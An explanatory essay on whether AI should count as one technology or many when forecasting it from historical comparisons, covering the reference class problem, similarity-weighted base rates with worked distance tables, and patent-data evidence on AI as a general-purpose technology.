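# Is AI one technology or many? The unit of analysis in forecasts from historical comparison

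## What counts as one case when AI is compared with past technologies

Forecasting by historical comparison means estimating what a new technology will do from what happened with similar older ones. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) use the method mainly to estimate when very capable systems will arrive and how likely those systems are to cause a catastrophe. The forecaster starts with a table in which each row is a past technology, such as the steam engine or the telephone. The columns list attributes that might matter, such as how many industries use the technology, whether armies use it, and how fast it improves. Another column lists the outcome, such as the number of years between the first working version and wide use. The forecaster adds a row for AI, fills in its attributes, finds the past technologies most like it, and looks at their outcomes.

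A forecaster who compares AI with past technologies in a table has to decide how many rows to give AI. The software that picks the next video on a phone and a drone that picks its own target are both called AI, but they differ in almost every column. The forecaster can give them one row with blended scores, or a row each. The *unit of analysis* is the thing that counts as one case when someone scores, compares or counts cases. *Lumping* means entering different AI systems as one case, and *splitting* means entering them as several. The forecaster makes this choice before collecting any data, and it can change which past technologies look most similar to AI.

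Published work differs on whether to treat AI as one technology or many. *Better Future through AI* (2019) treats it as one, not very different from computing and the World Wide Web, and expects it to spread in the same phases, from early adopters to business, then to consumers, until companies built around the technology take most of the market. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, leans toward treating AI as many technologies. According to the agenda, many subdisciplines of AI could each have the impact of a *general-purpose technology*, and each can be divided further into useful forecasting targets. A general-purpose technology is one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, produced separate forecasts for five scenarios. The scenarios with narrower systems had the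 earliest dates and the least uncertainty, a difference that a single question about "AI" would have hidden.

### Reference classes and base rates

The vocabulary is easier to learn on something with plenty of data. Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a particular aircraft is to have an accident on its next flight. The aircraft is a turboprop, whose turbine engines turn propellers, and it flies for a European airline that belongs to IATA, the airlines' trade association. The insurer picks a set of past flights and finds the share that ended in an accident. That set is the *reference class*, and the share is the *base rate*. For all commercial flights in 2025, IATA (2026) counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights, or 1.32 per million. The same aircraft also belongs to narrower classes, for which IATA's release and the slides of IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) give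 these rates per million flights:

| Class that contains the aircraft | 2024 | 2025 | Average 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All commercial flights | 1.42 | 1.32 | 1.27 |
| European airlines | 1.48 | 1.30 | 1.11 |
| IATA member airlines | 1.11 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Turboprops | 3.22 | 4.08 | 3.70 |
| Turboprops of IATA members | 1.12 | 1.08 | 1.16 |
| European turboprops | 0.00 | 3.69 | 0.74 |

None of these figures is wrong, yet the highest in the 2025 column is more than five times the lowest. The outcome also needs a definition. IATA's "accidents" include tail strikes and other damage that costs more than a million dollars to repair. Only eight of the 51 killed anyone, so an insurer who cares about deaths should start from a much smaller number.

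The insurer could compare aircraft one by one instead of choosing a class. *Coding* means giving each aircraft a score on every attribute in a fixed list, such as 1 for a turboprop and 0 for a jet, or 1 for a European airline and 0 for any other. In the simplest version, the distance between two aircraft is the number of attributes on which they differ. The *nearest neighbour* is the past case at the smallest distance from the case in question. One neighbour is weak evidence, so the insurer may prefer an average over many past cases in which closer ones count for more. If y is the outcome of a past case (1 for an accident, 0 for none) and w is its *similarity weight*, the estimate is the sum of w × y over all past cases, divided by the sum of w. If w is 1 inside some class and 0 outside it, the formula gives the base rate of that class. A reference class is therefore a crude similarity weighting,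 and an analyst who moves from classes to weights still has to decide which similarities matter.

That decision is hard even for aircraft. Turboprops had about four times the accident rate of jets in 2025. But the airlines outside IATA's safety audit fly mainly turboprops, and among IATA's own members the turboprop rate was only 1.08. Some of the difference between turboprops and jets may therefore be due to the operators rather than the aircraft.

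### The reference class problem

John Venn described this difficulty in 1876, when he pointed out that any single thing has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. His example was the chance that John Smith, a consumptive Englishman aged fifty, would live to sixty-one. The estimate depends on whether Smith is classed with Englishmen of fifty or with consumptives, because the two groups die at different rates. Hans Reichenbach later named this the reference class problem and advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Most writers still start from this advice.

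In *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, Thorn breaks the advice into two steps. If a share u of class R has some property, and the case at hand belongs to R, the forecaster has a reason to set the probability that the case has the property at u. That reason no longer holds if the forecaster knows of a smaller class within R that also contains the case and has a different share. For example, if Thorn knows that 5% of dogs have fleas, he may put the chance that the neighbour's dog Flint has them at 0.05. But Flint is a dachshund, so if Thorn had a reliable figure for dachshunds, he would use that instead.

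Applied to the turboprop, the advice leads from all flights to turboprops to European turboprops, which have too few accidents to give a stable rate. Their 2025 rate of 3.69 per million flights rests on three accidents in roughly 0.8 million flights, and a year earlier the rate was zero. One accident more or less would change the European turboprop rate by about 1.2 per million, but the worldwide rate by less than 0.03. How far to narrow the class therefore depends on what counts as "reliable". Averaging over five years steadies the figure but includes older flights that may be less like the next one.

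European turboprops and the turboprops of IATA members are rival classes that overlap, and neither contains the other, so "take the narrowest" does not settle which to use. The European class looks more than three times as dangerous as the members' class on the 2025 figures, but safer on the five-year averages. Reichenbach advised forming no judgment in such cases without reliable statistics for the overlap itself. Thorn finds this too strict. If 60% of small-breed dogs and 40% of boarhounds live to twelve, and Flint is a dachshund and so belongs to both groups, it seems reasonable to put Flint's chance somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Thorn argues at more length in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* against the received view that nothing follows from such frequencies. The range is a sensible place to start, but the true figure could lie outside it, since small-breed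 boarhounds could live to twelve more often than either of the groups they belong to.

For a new technology, a narrow reference class can be empty, not just too small to give a stable frequency. Comin and Hobijn (2009), in *The CHAT Dataset*, traced the spread of 104 technologies through 161 countries over about two centuries. Scoring those technologies on just seven yes-or-no attributes allows 128 combinations, more than there are technologies. A forecaster who insists on an exact match for AI will soon have a class with one past member or none. The narrowest class contains only the case itself, and Thorn notes that its frequency can only be zero or one, but nobody knows which when the technology's future is what we are trying to forecast.

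One solution, which Thorn traces to the philosopher Henry Kyburg, is to state each frequency as an interval and prefer the narrower class only when its interval adds information. Suppose 25% of Californians hold a degree, and all we know about southern Californians is that their share lies between 10% and 40%. The wider range is consistent with the statewide figure, so we would still use 25%, even for someone from San Diego. Two or three past technologies that closely resemble AI support only a very wide interval, so under Kyburg's rule they would seldom replace the record of technologies in general. This keeps the estimate stable, but technologies in general, from milking machines to cable television, may not tell us much about AI.

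Someone can also build a narrow class to mislead. Thorn describes a class of Flint and all the dachshunds that died before twelve. It is narrower than "dachshunds" but worthless, because whoever built it chose the members by the outcome it was meant to predict. A class such as "technologies that alarmed the public and then turned out harmless" would be a bad guide to AI risk for the same reason.

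Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem arises in some form for every account of probability informative enough to guide belief, including accounts that treat probability as a degree of confidence rather than a frequency. He thought that part of the problem dissolves once we treat all probabilities as conditional, because the accident risk given "turboprop" and the risk given "European airline" are then two different quantities. We still have to decide which one to act on. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can shrink the problem across a large set of predictions made together, but cannot solve it for an individual case. Such tools can help an insurer with thousands of aircraft, but a forecaster with one row of data for AI, or four, is much closer to the individual case.

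### Four AI systems and three choices

Four kinds of AI will serve as test cases. A *recommender system* ranks videos, posts or products for each user, mostly from records of what that user and similar users chose before. An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. A *language model* learns from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, and the same training lets it answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. It is the leading example of a *general-purpose model*, a single trained model that performs many different kinds of task. *Superintelligence* is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field.

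The question of whether AI is one technology or many combines three decisions that a forecaster can make separately. The obvious one is whether a recommender system and an autonomous weapon are similar enough in kind to count as one case.

The comparison also depends on when AI is said to have started. The field took its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. The present wave of deep learning, which trains large layered networks on data, is usually dated to 2012, when such a network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The public met chatbots in late 2022. At the end of 2026, AI is therefore seventy, fourteen or four years old, and any measure of time since the start depends on which date is used. Older technologies also lack clear start dates. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, observe that general-purpose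 technologies start out crude, with few uses, and gradually become widely used. They think the electronic computer clearly became one between 1950 and 1990, but that the exact date and the critical invention are open to argument.

The remaining decision is how large a unit to count as one case. In aviation, the unit could be the whole field, a family of aircraft such as the Boeing 737, a single airframe, or a single flight. In AI, it could be the whole field, a family of models, one trained model, or one deployment of that model, say in a hospital's booking office. IATA can publish accident rates because its unit is the flight, and there are tens of millions of flights a year. If the unit is the whole field, AI supplies one case. General-purpose models make the choice of unit matter more than it used to, since one trained model can suggest films in one product and write code in another. That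 counts as one case if the unit is the model and two if the unit is the deployment.

### The past needs a unit too

The same question applies to the rows already in the table. Comin and Hobijn's dataset has one row for electricity, measured by output. Steel has seven, mostly divided by type of furnace. Ships have ten, because sail, steam and motor vessels appear separately and in combination, once by number and once by tonnage. Health care has 44, with separate rows for heart, liver, lung, kidney and bone-marrow transplants. An average that counted every row equally would give health care about 42% of the weight and electricity less than 1%. Comin and Hobijn collected the data to study how technologies spread, and defined "technology" broadly so that users could choose the subset that fits their question. A forecaster who uses every row without choosing a subset accepts these weights, which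 is probably a bad choice.

Electricity may not be a single case, since the dynamo, the grid and the factory motor have different histories. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe how American factories long used electric motors to turn the old shafts, each of which drove a group of machines. Only in the 1920s, with cheap power from large regional utilities and a boom in new plants, did many firms give each machine its own motor and change the factory layout. Electricity's share of the power used in manufacturing rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. A forecaster who treats "electricity" as the case counts from the nineteenth-century dynamo and finds a wait of decades before the surge in productivity, while one who treats "a motor on every machine" as the case counts from a later date.

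David and Wright treat the dynamo as the main technology and the assembly line, automated materials handling and continuous chemical processing as subsidiary to it, partly, they admit, for brevity and unity of theme. They also worry that lists of general-purpose technologies have grown longer than the historical record supports, and that some entries may be sub-categories of deeper breakthroughs. Bekar and colleagues defend a longer list, but report that other scholars accept only two or three such technologies since the industrial revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) draws on work that uses a still coarser unit, dividing the period since 1770 into five technological transformations, each with its own cluster of inventions. So a forecaster who looks for precedents among "general-purpose technologies" may find a couple of dozen or only a few, depending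 on whose list they use.

Forecasters don't need to settle whether AI is one technology or many, but the things they compare should be similar in scope. The whole field of AI is comparable to electricity or computing, while a single language model is more like one design of furnace. If a table lists "AI" beside the electric arc furnace, AI will tend to look broader and slower to mature simply because it is a whole field and the furnace is a single technology.

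There are four main views on how to choose the unit for AI. The first is that AI is one case, because its systems share methods, hardware and a body of research. The opposite view is that recommender systems, autonomous weapons and language models are separate cases, because they differ in what they do, who controls them and how they could cause harm. The third is that the important distinction is between existing AI and superintelligence, which should be its own case however the rest is divided. The fourth is to use *partial pooling*, which estimates the groups together and lets the data determine how far each group's estimate moves toward the common average.

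## How lumping and splitting change the nearest historical comparison

A small table shows how the choice of unit changes which past technology is the nearest comparison. It scores four kinds of AI and seven past technologies from 0 to 10 on three attributes. Breadth of use is how much of the economy and daily life a technology reaches. The destructive ceiling is the worst harm it could plausibly do. Independence from an operator is how far it acts without anyone directing it. A land mine scores 7 on independence because it goes off without an operator deciding when, while a nuclear weapon scores 1 because somebody has to launch it. The scores are invented to illustrate the method, and readers who disagree with one can change it and recalculate.

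| Case | Breadth of use | Destructive ceiling | Independence from an operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender system | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Autonomous weapon | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Language model | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Superintelligence | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| AI as one case (average of the four) | 6.75 | 5.75 | 6.5 |
| Television | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Electricity | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Internet | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Industrial chemistry | 8 | 6 | 1 |
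| Land mines | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Engineered pathogens | 1 | 9 | 9 |

The usual measure of closeness is the Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance of school geometry. If an AI system scores x₁, x₂ and x₃, and a past technology scores z₁, z₂ and z₃, the distance between them is

d = √[(x₁ − z₁)² + (x₂ − z₂)² + (x₃ − z₃)²]

Recommender systems and the internet differ by 3, 1 and 2 on the three scales, so the distance between them is √(9 + 1 + 4), or 3.74. The largest possible distance is 17.32. The smallest figure in each column is in bold.

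| Distance to | Recommender system | Autonomous weapon | Language model | Superintelligence | AI as one case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 4.12 | 11.00 | 6.16 | 13.78 | 8.05 |
| Electricity | 4.24 | 11.92 | 4.58 | 12.04 | 7.41 |
| Internet | **3.74** | 11.05 | **3.32** | 10.63 | 6.19 |
| Industrial chemistry | 5.10 | 9.27 | 4.58 | 10.05 | **5.65** |
| Land mines | 7.35 | **2.00** | 8.31 | 10.72 | 5.82 |
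| Nuclear weapons | 11.05 | 6.78 | 11.53 | 13.45 | 9.69 |
| Engineered pathogens | 10.49 | 2.83 | 10.25 | **9.11** | 7.06 |

A forecaster who lumps AI into one technology would study the history of industrial chemistry. One who splits it would study the internet for recommender systems and language models, land mines for autonomous weapons, and engineered pathogens for superintelligence. Chemistry is not the nearest neighbour of any of the four. Pathogens are the nearest neighbour of superintelligence but still a poor guide to it, since the distance between them, 9.11, is more than half the largest possible.

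### Why the average has a neighbour of its own

The blended row describes a technology that nobody has built, one about as widely used as a recommender system and almost as independent as an autonomous weapon. There is no reason to expect that its nearest neighbour among past technologies is close to any of the four systems in the blend.

Lumping the four kinds of AI together selects the past technology with the smallest mean squared distance to them. For any past technology, this mean equals its squared distance to the blended row plus 26.625, a constant that measures how far the four kinds are spread around their own average. Because the constant is the same for every past technology, both measures rank the technologies in the same order. The mean is 58.5 for chemistry, 60.5 for land mines, 65 for the internet and 76.5 for pathogens. Chemistry is only the fourth-closest match for recommender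 systems and for autonomous weapons, but it is the closest to the blended row because it is not very far from any of the four kinds.

A past technology that is moderately like all AI systems may be a fair guide to something they affect together, such as total demand for computer chips. It is a bad guide when one kind of system determines the outcome. The worst accident, for example, will come from whichever system is most dangerous, and averaging that system's scores with a video recommender's hides the danger. A forecaster could lump by taking the highest score in each column instead of the mean. The combined row would then be 10, 10, 10, the same as superintelligence's, and its nearest comparison would again be pathogens.

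Chemistry is also only slightly closer than land mines, at a distance of 5.65 against 5.82. If the forecaster leaves out superintelligence because it doesn't exist yet, the average of the other three is 5.67, 4.33 and 5.33. Land mines then become the closer match, at 5.00 against 5.20 for chemistry. It would be odd to conclude that AI as a whole most resembles a land mine once we leave out its most dangerous form. Forecasters who report a nearest neighbour should also report the runner-up and the difference in distance.

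### Changing the columns and the list of systems

If the forecaster drops independence from an operator and keeps the other two attributes, the nearest neighbour of superintelligence becomes industrial chemistry, at a distance of 4.47, while pathogens are still 9.06 away. Chemistry and superintelligence differ by 9 points on independence, which accounted for 81 of their original squared distance of 101. Pathogens and superintelligence differ by only one point on independence, and almost all of their distance comes from breadth.

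The nearest neighbour of recommender systems also changes, from the internet to television, which is only 1.00 away, and autonomous weapons are now exactly as close to pathogens as to land mines. Lumped AI stays with chemistry, but the distance falls from 5.65 to 1.27. A loose match now looks like an excellent one only because the forecaster has dropped the attribute on which AI and chemistry differ most. Dropping an attribute can never increase a distance, so a short list of attributes tends to make historical analogies look better than they are.

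The nearest comparison also depends on which AI systems are listed. Suppose a forecaster adds separate rows for chatbots and image generators, and gives both the language model's scores because one general-purpose model often does both jobs. The average of the six kinds is then 7.50, 5.17 and 6.00. Chemistry is still nearest, at 5.09, but the internet is now second, at 5.19, and land mines drop to fourth. If the forecaster also adds coding assistants with the same scores, the internet becomes nearest to AI as a whole, at 4.91 against 4.97 for chemistry. A forecaster who lumps AI together therefore still has to decide how finely to split it, because adding three product names for much the same model was enough to replace chemistry with the internet.

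### Counting every past case

The weighted average from the aircraft example can draw on all seven past technologies instead of one neighbour. With w for the similarity weight and y for the outcome, as before, the similarity-weighted base rate is

p = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The formula still needs a rule that turns distances into weights. *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity* (Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, 2009) uses w = e⁻ᵈ, so each extra unit of distance divides the weight by about 2.7. Its main example is a patient, Mary, who asks how likely an operation is to succeed. Many earlier patients were somewhat like her, but none matched her in age, body weight and blood pressure, so a strict reference class would be empty.

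The formula can be applied to an outcome that is easy to check, such as whether a technology ended up in most homes in rich countries. Television, electricity and the internet score 1, and the other four score 0. The weighted rate is 0.89 for recommender systems, 0.82 for language models, 0.15 for superintelligence and almost zero for autonomous weapons. The mean of those four rates is 0.47, more than 50% higher than the 0.29 for lumped AI. The two figures differ because lumping averages the scores before estimating the rate, while the mean averages the estimates afterwards.

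The 0.15 for superintelligence deserves less trust than the other estimates. Its seven weights add up to about 0.0002, against 0.2 for autonomous weapons, because every past case is so far away. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes that information, so an estimate from remote cases looks as reliable as one from close cases. The formula also can't extend a trend beyond the edge of the data. Gilboa and colleagues imagine an outcome that occurs in 10% of cases scoring 1 on some attribute, 20% of those scoring 2, and so on, up to 40% of those scoring 4. Most people would guess 50% for a case that scores 5, but a weighted average of past cases can never go above 40%. Superintelligence, which scores 10 in every column, is also beyond the edge of the data. And because the formula only averages past cases, it gives a probability of zero to any outcome that no past technology has had.

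Weights can also apply to the attributes. Gilboa and colleagues multiply each squared difference in the distance formula by a weight for that attribute, so dropping a column is the same as giving it a weight of zero. They propose to estimate the weights from past cases. For each candidate set of weights, the analyst predicts each past case's outcome from the other cases, then keeps the set with the smallest total squared error. With thousands of patients, this procedure replaces the analyst's own choice of weights, but with seven technologies and three weights it would mostly fit chance patterns.

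### Duplicate rows

Splitting the historical technologies also changes the weighted rate. Suppose the forecaster replaces industrial chemistry with fertilisers, explosives, dyes and plastics, and gives all four the scores that chemistry had. The nearest neighbour of lumped AI changes only in name, because copies don't change any distance. But chemistry's share of the total weight rises from 34% to 67%, and the estimate for lumped AI falls from 0.29 to 0.14. If the forecaster instead leaves chemistry whole and splits the internet into the web, email and file sharing, the estimate rises to 0.49. Comin and Hobijn's dataset has the same problem on a larger scale, with dozens of rows for health care.

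Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, derive the formula from a few axioms. They explicitly assume that the same case may appear several times in a database and that each appearance adds information. This is reasonable for a second patient with the same symptoms, but not for a second label on the same technology. They also prove that repeating the whole database any number of times leaves every probability unchanged, so the harm comes from splitting some technologies more finely than others.

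Historical events pose the same difficulty when they have no natural boundaries. Gilboa and colleagues discuss an investor who wants to estimate the probability of another war in the Middle East. If each year is a case, a long war counts several times and a year with two wars counts once. They conclude that splitting and merging cases will change the frequency, and they doubt that any method yields an objective probability for such a question. Their deeper concern is that wars influence later wars, whereas one patient's operation rarely affects another's. Technologies look more like wars in this respect. The internet runs on electricity, for example, so its spread was hardly independent of electricity's.

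Climate scientists face the duplicate problem on a large scale. *ClimateSet* (2023), a collection of climate-model output for training machine-learning systems, includes up to 97 runs of some models and a single run of others. Training on all of it without weights would skew the results heavily toward the models with many runs. An obvious remedy is to give each model the same total weight, but near-copies also appear under different names, because some institutes borrow another's atmospheric model and some models are newer versions of older ones. Researchers therefore have to decide how alike two entries must be to count as one before they can assign weights. Forecasters face the same question when they decide whether to count AI as one technology or many.

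Weighting by quality instead is no easier. In discussing the arguments against weighting climate models, Knutti et al. (2017) point out that weather forecasters can measure their skill by checking their forecasts repeatedly, while confidence in a long-range projection has to rest partly on judgment. Confidence in forecasts about new technologies also has to rest partly on judgment, and these forecasts have far less theory behind them than climate projections do.

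### Similarity needs a choice of attributes

All these formulas start from columns that somebody picked. The philosopher Nelson Goodman, in *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), a French translation of his 1972 essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, argued that a longer list of attributes would make that choice matter more. If we count every property two things share, and treat belonging to any group of things, however arbitrary, as a property, then any two things in a world of n things belong together to exactly 2ⁿ⁻² groups. In a world of eight things, made up of the seven past technologies and a language model, the language model shares 64 groups with each past technology, including the internet and land mines.

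Satosi Watanabe reached the same result in 1969 by counting descriptions instead of groups. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, sets out this "theorem of the ugly duckling", according to which a duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans. For example, the internet is widely used but not a weapon, land mines are a weapon but not widely used, and gunpowder is both. On these two attributes, the internet differs from gunpowder once and from land mines twice. A third attribute, "widely used or a weapon, but not both", applies to the internet and land mines but not to gunpowder. With it included, every pair differs on exactly two of the three attributes, so the internet is no closer to gunpowder than to land mines.

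Most of us would call the third attribute a cheat, but we can't justify that by counting attributes, since "widely used or a weapon, but not both" is true of the internet just as "widely used" is. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) proved a general theorem that covers both the duckling and Goodman's better-known puzzle about "grue", which describes things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, yet nobody expects emeralds first examined after that date to be blue.

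Blumson keeps the idea that similar things share properties but weights the properties by how natural or important they are, so that contrived ones count for little. Goodman had considered importance and thought it too unstable to settle anything, because it varies with who is comparing and why. At an airport, the pilot cares about a suitcase's weight and the passenger about its destination, so they will disagree about which suitcases are alike. This is a serious objection to an all-purpose measure of similarity, but much less serious for a forecaster with a definite question. A forecaster estimating how fast AI will spread has good reason to give weight to breadth of use and little reason to give weight to the most destruction AI could cause, while the reverse is true for one estimating the worst accident. They can use different weights and find different nearest comparisons for the same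 system without either being wrong. But neither can reuse a comparison found for one question to answer the other.

Another of Goodman's examples shows a problem with lumping. There are three discs, one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Any two share a colour, but no colour is common to all three. Likewise, even if recommender systems resemble language models and language models resemble autonomous weapons, the resemblances may be different, and the word "AI" may then cover a group with nothing in common that would help a forecast.

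### The US patent classes

The United States Patent and Trademark Office has grouped inventions into classes for almost two centuries. Examiners have repeatedly split, merged and abolished classes, moving the old patents each time. Lafond and Kim (2018), in *Long-run dynamics of the U.S. patent classification system*, followed about ten million patents through this system, which had 474 main classes near its end. Of the patents granted in 1976, 40% were in a different main class by 2015.

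Workload as well as similarity shaped the patent classes. When the number of classes rose from 22 to 36 in 1868, the commissioner explained that subjects such as paper and sewing machines had drawn so many inventors that they had to be divided to share the work fairly among examiners. Nineteenth-century examiners grouped inventions by trade and kept devices for cooling beer apart from devices for cooling milk, but their successors grouped by function and put both under "Heat exchange". A later subclass for dispensing liquids holds both a water pistol and a holy-water dispenser. Both principles are sensible, but they place the same invention alongside different ones.

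The patent office created a class for artificial intelligence in 1998 and moved more than 1,200 earlier patents into it, most of them from two computing classes that it has since abolished. The oldest, from 1963, is for an "adaptive neuron", an early relative of today's neural networks. Examiners had first filed it under electrical communications, so a forecaster working from the classes of 1963 would have compared it with signalling equipment.

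This is a problem for anyone who tests a forecasting method on the past. Lafond and Kim point out that today's classes reflect what people learned later about which inventions belonged together, so a method that uses them to "predict" the 1980s uses some information that wasn't available then. They don't think the distortion is usually large, and they still recommend the current classes for most research because they are consistent. They also studied only one country's main classes, and France kept the same number of main groups, twenty, from 1853 to 1904. But their warning applies more strongly to a table of seven technologies than to one of ten million patents. In 1882 the American patent office set up a class called "Electricity". Electrical transmission, communications and computers later had separate classes, but nobody drawing up a table in 1882 could have known to give them separate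 rows.

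## The case for treating AI as one technology

People who treat AI as one technology often compare it with electricity. Trams and toasters have little in common, but historians write about both under "electrification" because the same generators and wires made both possible. They think a recommender system and an autonomous weapon are related in the same way. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, describes AI as a possible general-purpose technology, alongside steam, electricity and computing. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, list sixteen earlier general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants through writing and the steam engine to the internet. If AI belongs on that list, forecasters already have a reference class for it and can treat AI as a single entry.

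Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, makes the same comparison about war. Although he wrote a book on one application, autonomous weapons, he says in Air University's *Highlighting Artificial Intelligence* that AI is less like hypersonic weapons, a discrete technology, than like electricity, which enables many others. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*, he also compares AI to the internal combustion engine and computer networks. He argues that during the industrial revolutions, nations rose and fell according to how fast they industrialised, and oil became something countries would fight over. A study of only the new guns would have missed most of these changes.

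### Three criteria

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" in the 1990s, along with its three criteria: wide use, steady improvement and further inventions. The third criterion is that the technology makes research more productive in the industries that use it, so that they produce inventions of their own, such as the new factory layouts that followed the electric motor.

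Wide use alone is not enough. Baily and colleagues contrast the dynamo with the light bulb. Almost everyone needs light to work, so the bulb raised productivity as it spread, but the direct gains stopped growing once every workplace had bulbs. The dynamo kept improving and prompting new machines and new ways to organise production.

The effects of one technology can show up in almost every industry at once. David and Wright found that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major groups of American manufacturing industries in the 1920s. They credit electrification, together with a rise in wages after mass immigration from Europe ended. A forecaster who treated each industry as a separate case would have counted much the same event 13 times, so here the duplicate problem is a reason to group the cases together.

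Baily and colleagues check generative AI, the kind that produces text, images, code and other material, against each criterion:

- **Spread.** One survey found that 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI. Business surveys of AI in general disagreed widely. About 9% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used it to produce goods or services, while 72% of the mostly large firms in a McKinsey survey used it somewhere in the business.
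- **Improvement.** Better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024.
- **Further inventions.** Companies had built programming assistants, software that connects models to robots, and a tool that helps control-room staff balance an electricity grid.

They conclude that generative AI qualifies. They also class it with the compound microscope, as an invention that makes research itself more efficient.

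This supports treating AI as one technology less than it seems to. Baily and colleagues focused on generative AI partly because people use "AI" so broadly that it is difficult to discuss its effect on productivity coherently, so they separated generative AI from other kinds before classifying it. Other economists had already asked whether older kinds of machine learning, including those that match customers to products, were a general-purpose technology. But even if generative AI and older machine learning are both general-purpose technologies, they aren't necessarily the same one, just as steam and electricity aren't.

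### Four ways to count AI patents

Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, tested how much AI's status as a general purpose technology depends on what counts as AI. They used four methods to pick out the AI patents among US patents granted from 1990 to 2019. The first searches the text for about forty terms, such as "neural network" and "robot". The second takes every patent that cites a scientific paper on AI. The third, from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), combines keywords with patent classes. The fourth, from the US patent office, uses a machine-learning program trained on examples.

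The four methods together found 735,565 AI patents, but only 10,859 of them, less than 2%, appeared in the results of all four. No two methods overlapped by more than about 20%. In 2019, AI made up 3% of new patents by the narrowest method and nearly 17% by the broadest.

Hötte and colleagues then measured each set for growth, spread and complementarity. For spread, they looked at which technological fields later cited the AI patents. If s is the share of citations that comes from one field, the generality index is

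G = 1 − Σ s²

with citations from a patent's own field left out. The index is 0 if all the citations come from one field and 0.75 if they come equally from four. For complementarity, they counted the fields to which examiners had assigned each patent, on the reasoning that an invention filed under several fields combines with more kinds of technology.

| | Keywords | Science citations | WIPO | US patent office |
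|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI patents | 67,187 | 178,004 | 158,652 | 595,047 |
| Average growth per year | 16% | 15% | 14% | 13% |
| Generality index, broad fields | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Narrow fields per patent | 1.88 | 1.97 | 2.05 | 1.64 |

All four sets show the expected traits to some degree. The keyword set is the smallest, but it has the fastest growth and the widest spread. The patent office's set is the largest and comes last on all three measures. Its growth rate is the only one that differs significantly from the others. The recent trends differ more, with growth speeding up in the keyword and WIPO sets and slowing down in the other two. Hötte and colleagues warn that anyone who wants AI to look like a strong general-purpose technology could get that result by choosing the keyword set.

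Those who treat AI as one technology can fairly say that it passed under four very different definitions. The variety of inventions counted as AI does not seem to fully explain this result. A varied set does attract citations from many fields, and American patents as a whole score higher on the generality index than any of the AI sets. But if variety were the whole explanation, the largest AI set should have scored highest, and it scored lowest. The average AI patent also drew citations from more fields than the average patent did.

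The comparison groups are a bigger problem for those who treat AI as one technology. Hötte and colleagues ran the same tests on other technologies proposed as general-purpose and could not distinguish AI's growth from theirs. Biochemistry, genetic engineering and nanotechnology all scored high on generality. The patent record therefore supports grouping AI with nanotechnology as much as with electricity, and a forecaster would expect quite different things from the two comparisons.

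Patent measures can also fail to identify a general-purpose technology. In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used similar measures and concluded that electricity was not one, because chemical patents were cited more widely. Bekar and colleagues reply that inventors of electrical appliances rarely cite patents on electricity, and cite them less as electricity becomes commonplace. So although a good score on these tests is some evidence that a technology is general-purpose, a poor score hardly counts against it.

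*An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (Leusin, Jindra and Hain, 2021) comes closer than the evidence above to showing whether AI inventions belong together. It covers 42,971 AI inventions filed worldwide between 1974 and 2018 and measures how often pairs of technological fields occurred together compared with chance. AI's core fields stayed the same throughout, and AI as a whole became more closely related, but inventions within the core grew more distinct from one another. Leusin and colleagues doubt that the general-purpose framework suits AI, partly because AI can be built into almost any other technology, which makes its spread hard to measure. Their data end before general-purpose models became common, and those models are now the best evidence for treating AI as one technology.

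### Shared methods, chips and models

Bekar and colleagues define a general-purpose technology as a single technology or a closely related group. They treat electricity as all the knowledge of how to generate and distribute current, with the dynamo and the transformer as parts of it. By analogy, AI is the knowledge of how to train models on data. An autonomous weapon is then a product that uses AI, just as a tram uses electricity, and differences between such products are no reason to treat AI as several technologies.

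Different uses of AI draw on shared knowledge. Neural networks in every domain rely on the same basic procedures, as Kerry and Mishra (2025) acknowledge in *The myth of the monolith*, even though they argue that AI is not one thing. Training repeatedly measures a network's errors, works out how much each of its internal numbers contributed to them, and adjusts those numbers slightly. Hötte and colleagues note that because AI systems have similar structures, progress in one use, such as machine vision, can help another, such as self-driving cars.

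The systems also compete for the same chips. Scharre, in the Council on Foreign Relations interview, names data, computing hardware and algorithms as the key technical inputs to machine learning. When the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, it did not have to decide which uses of AI to hold back. One row for AI is reasonable in a forecast of chip supply, or of anything that depends mainly on it.

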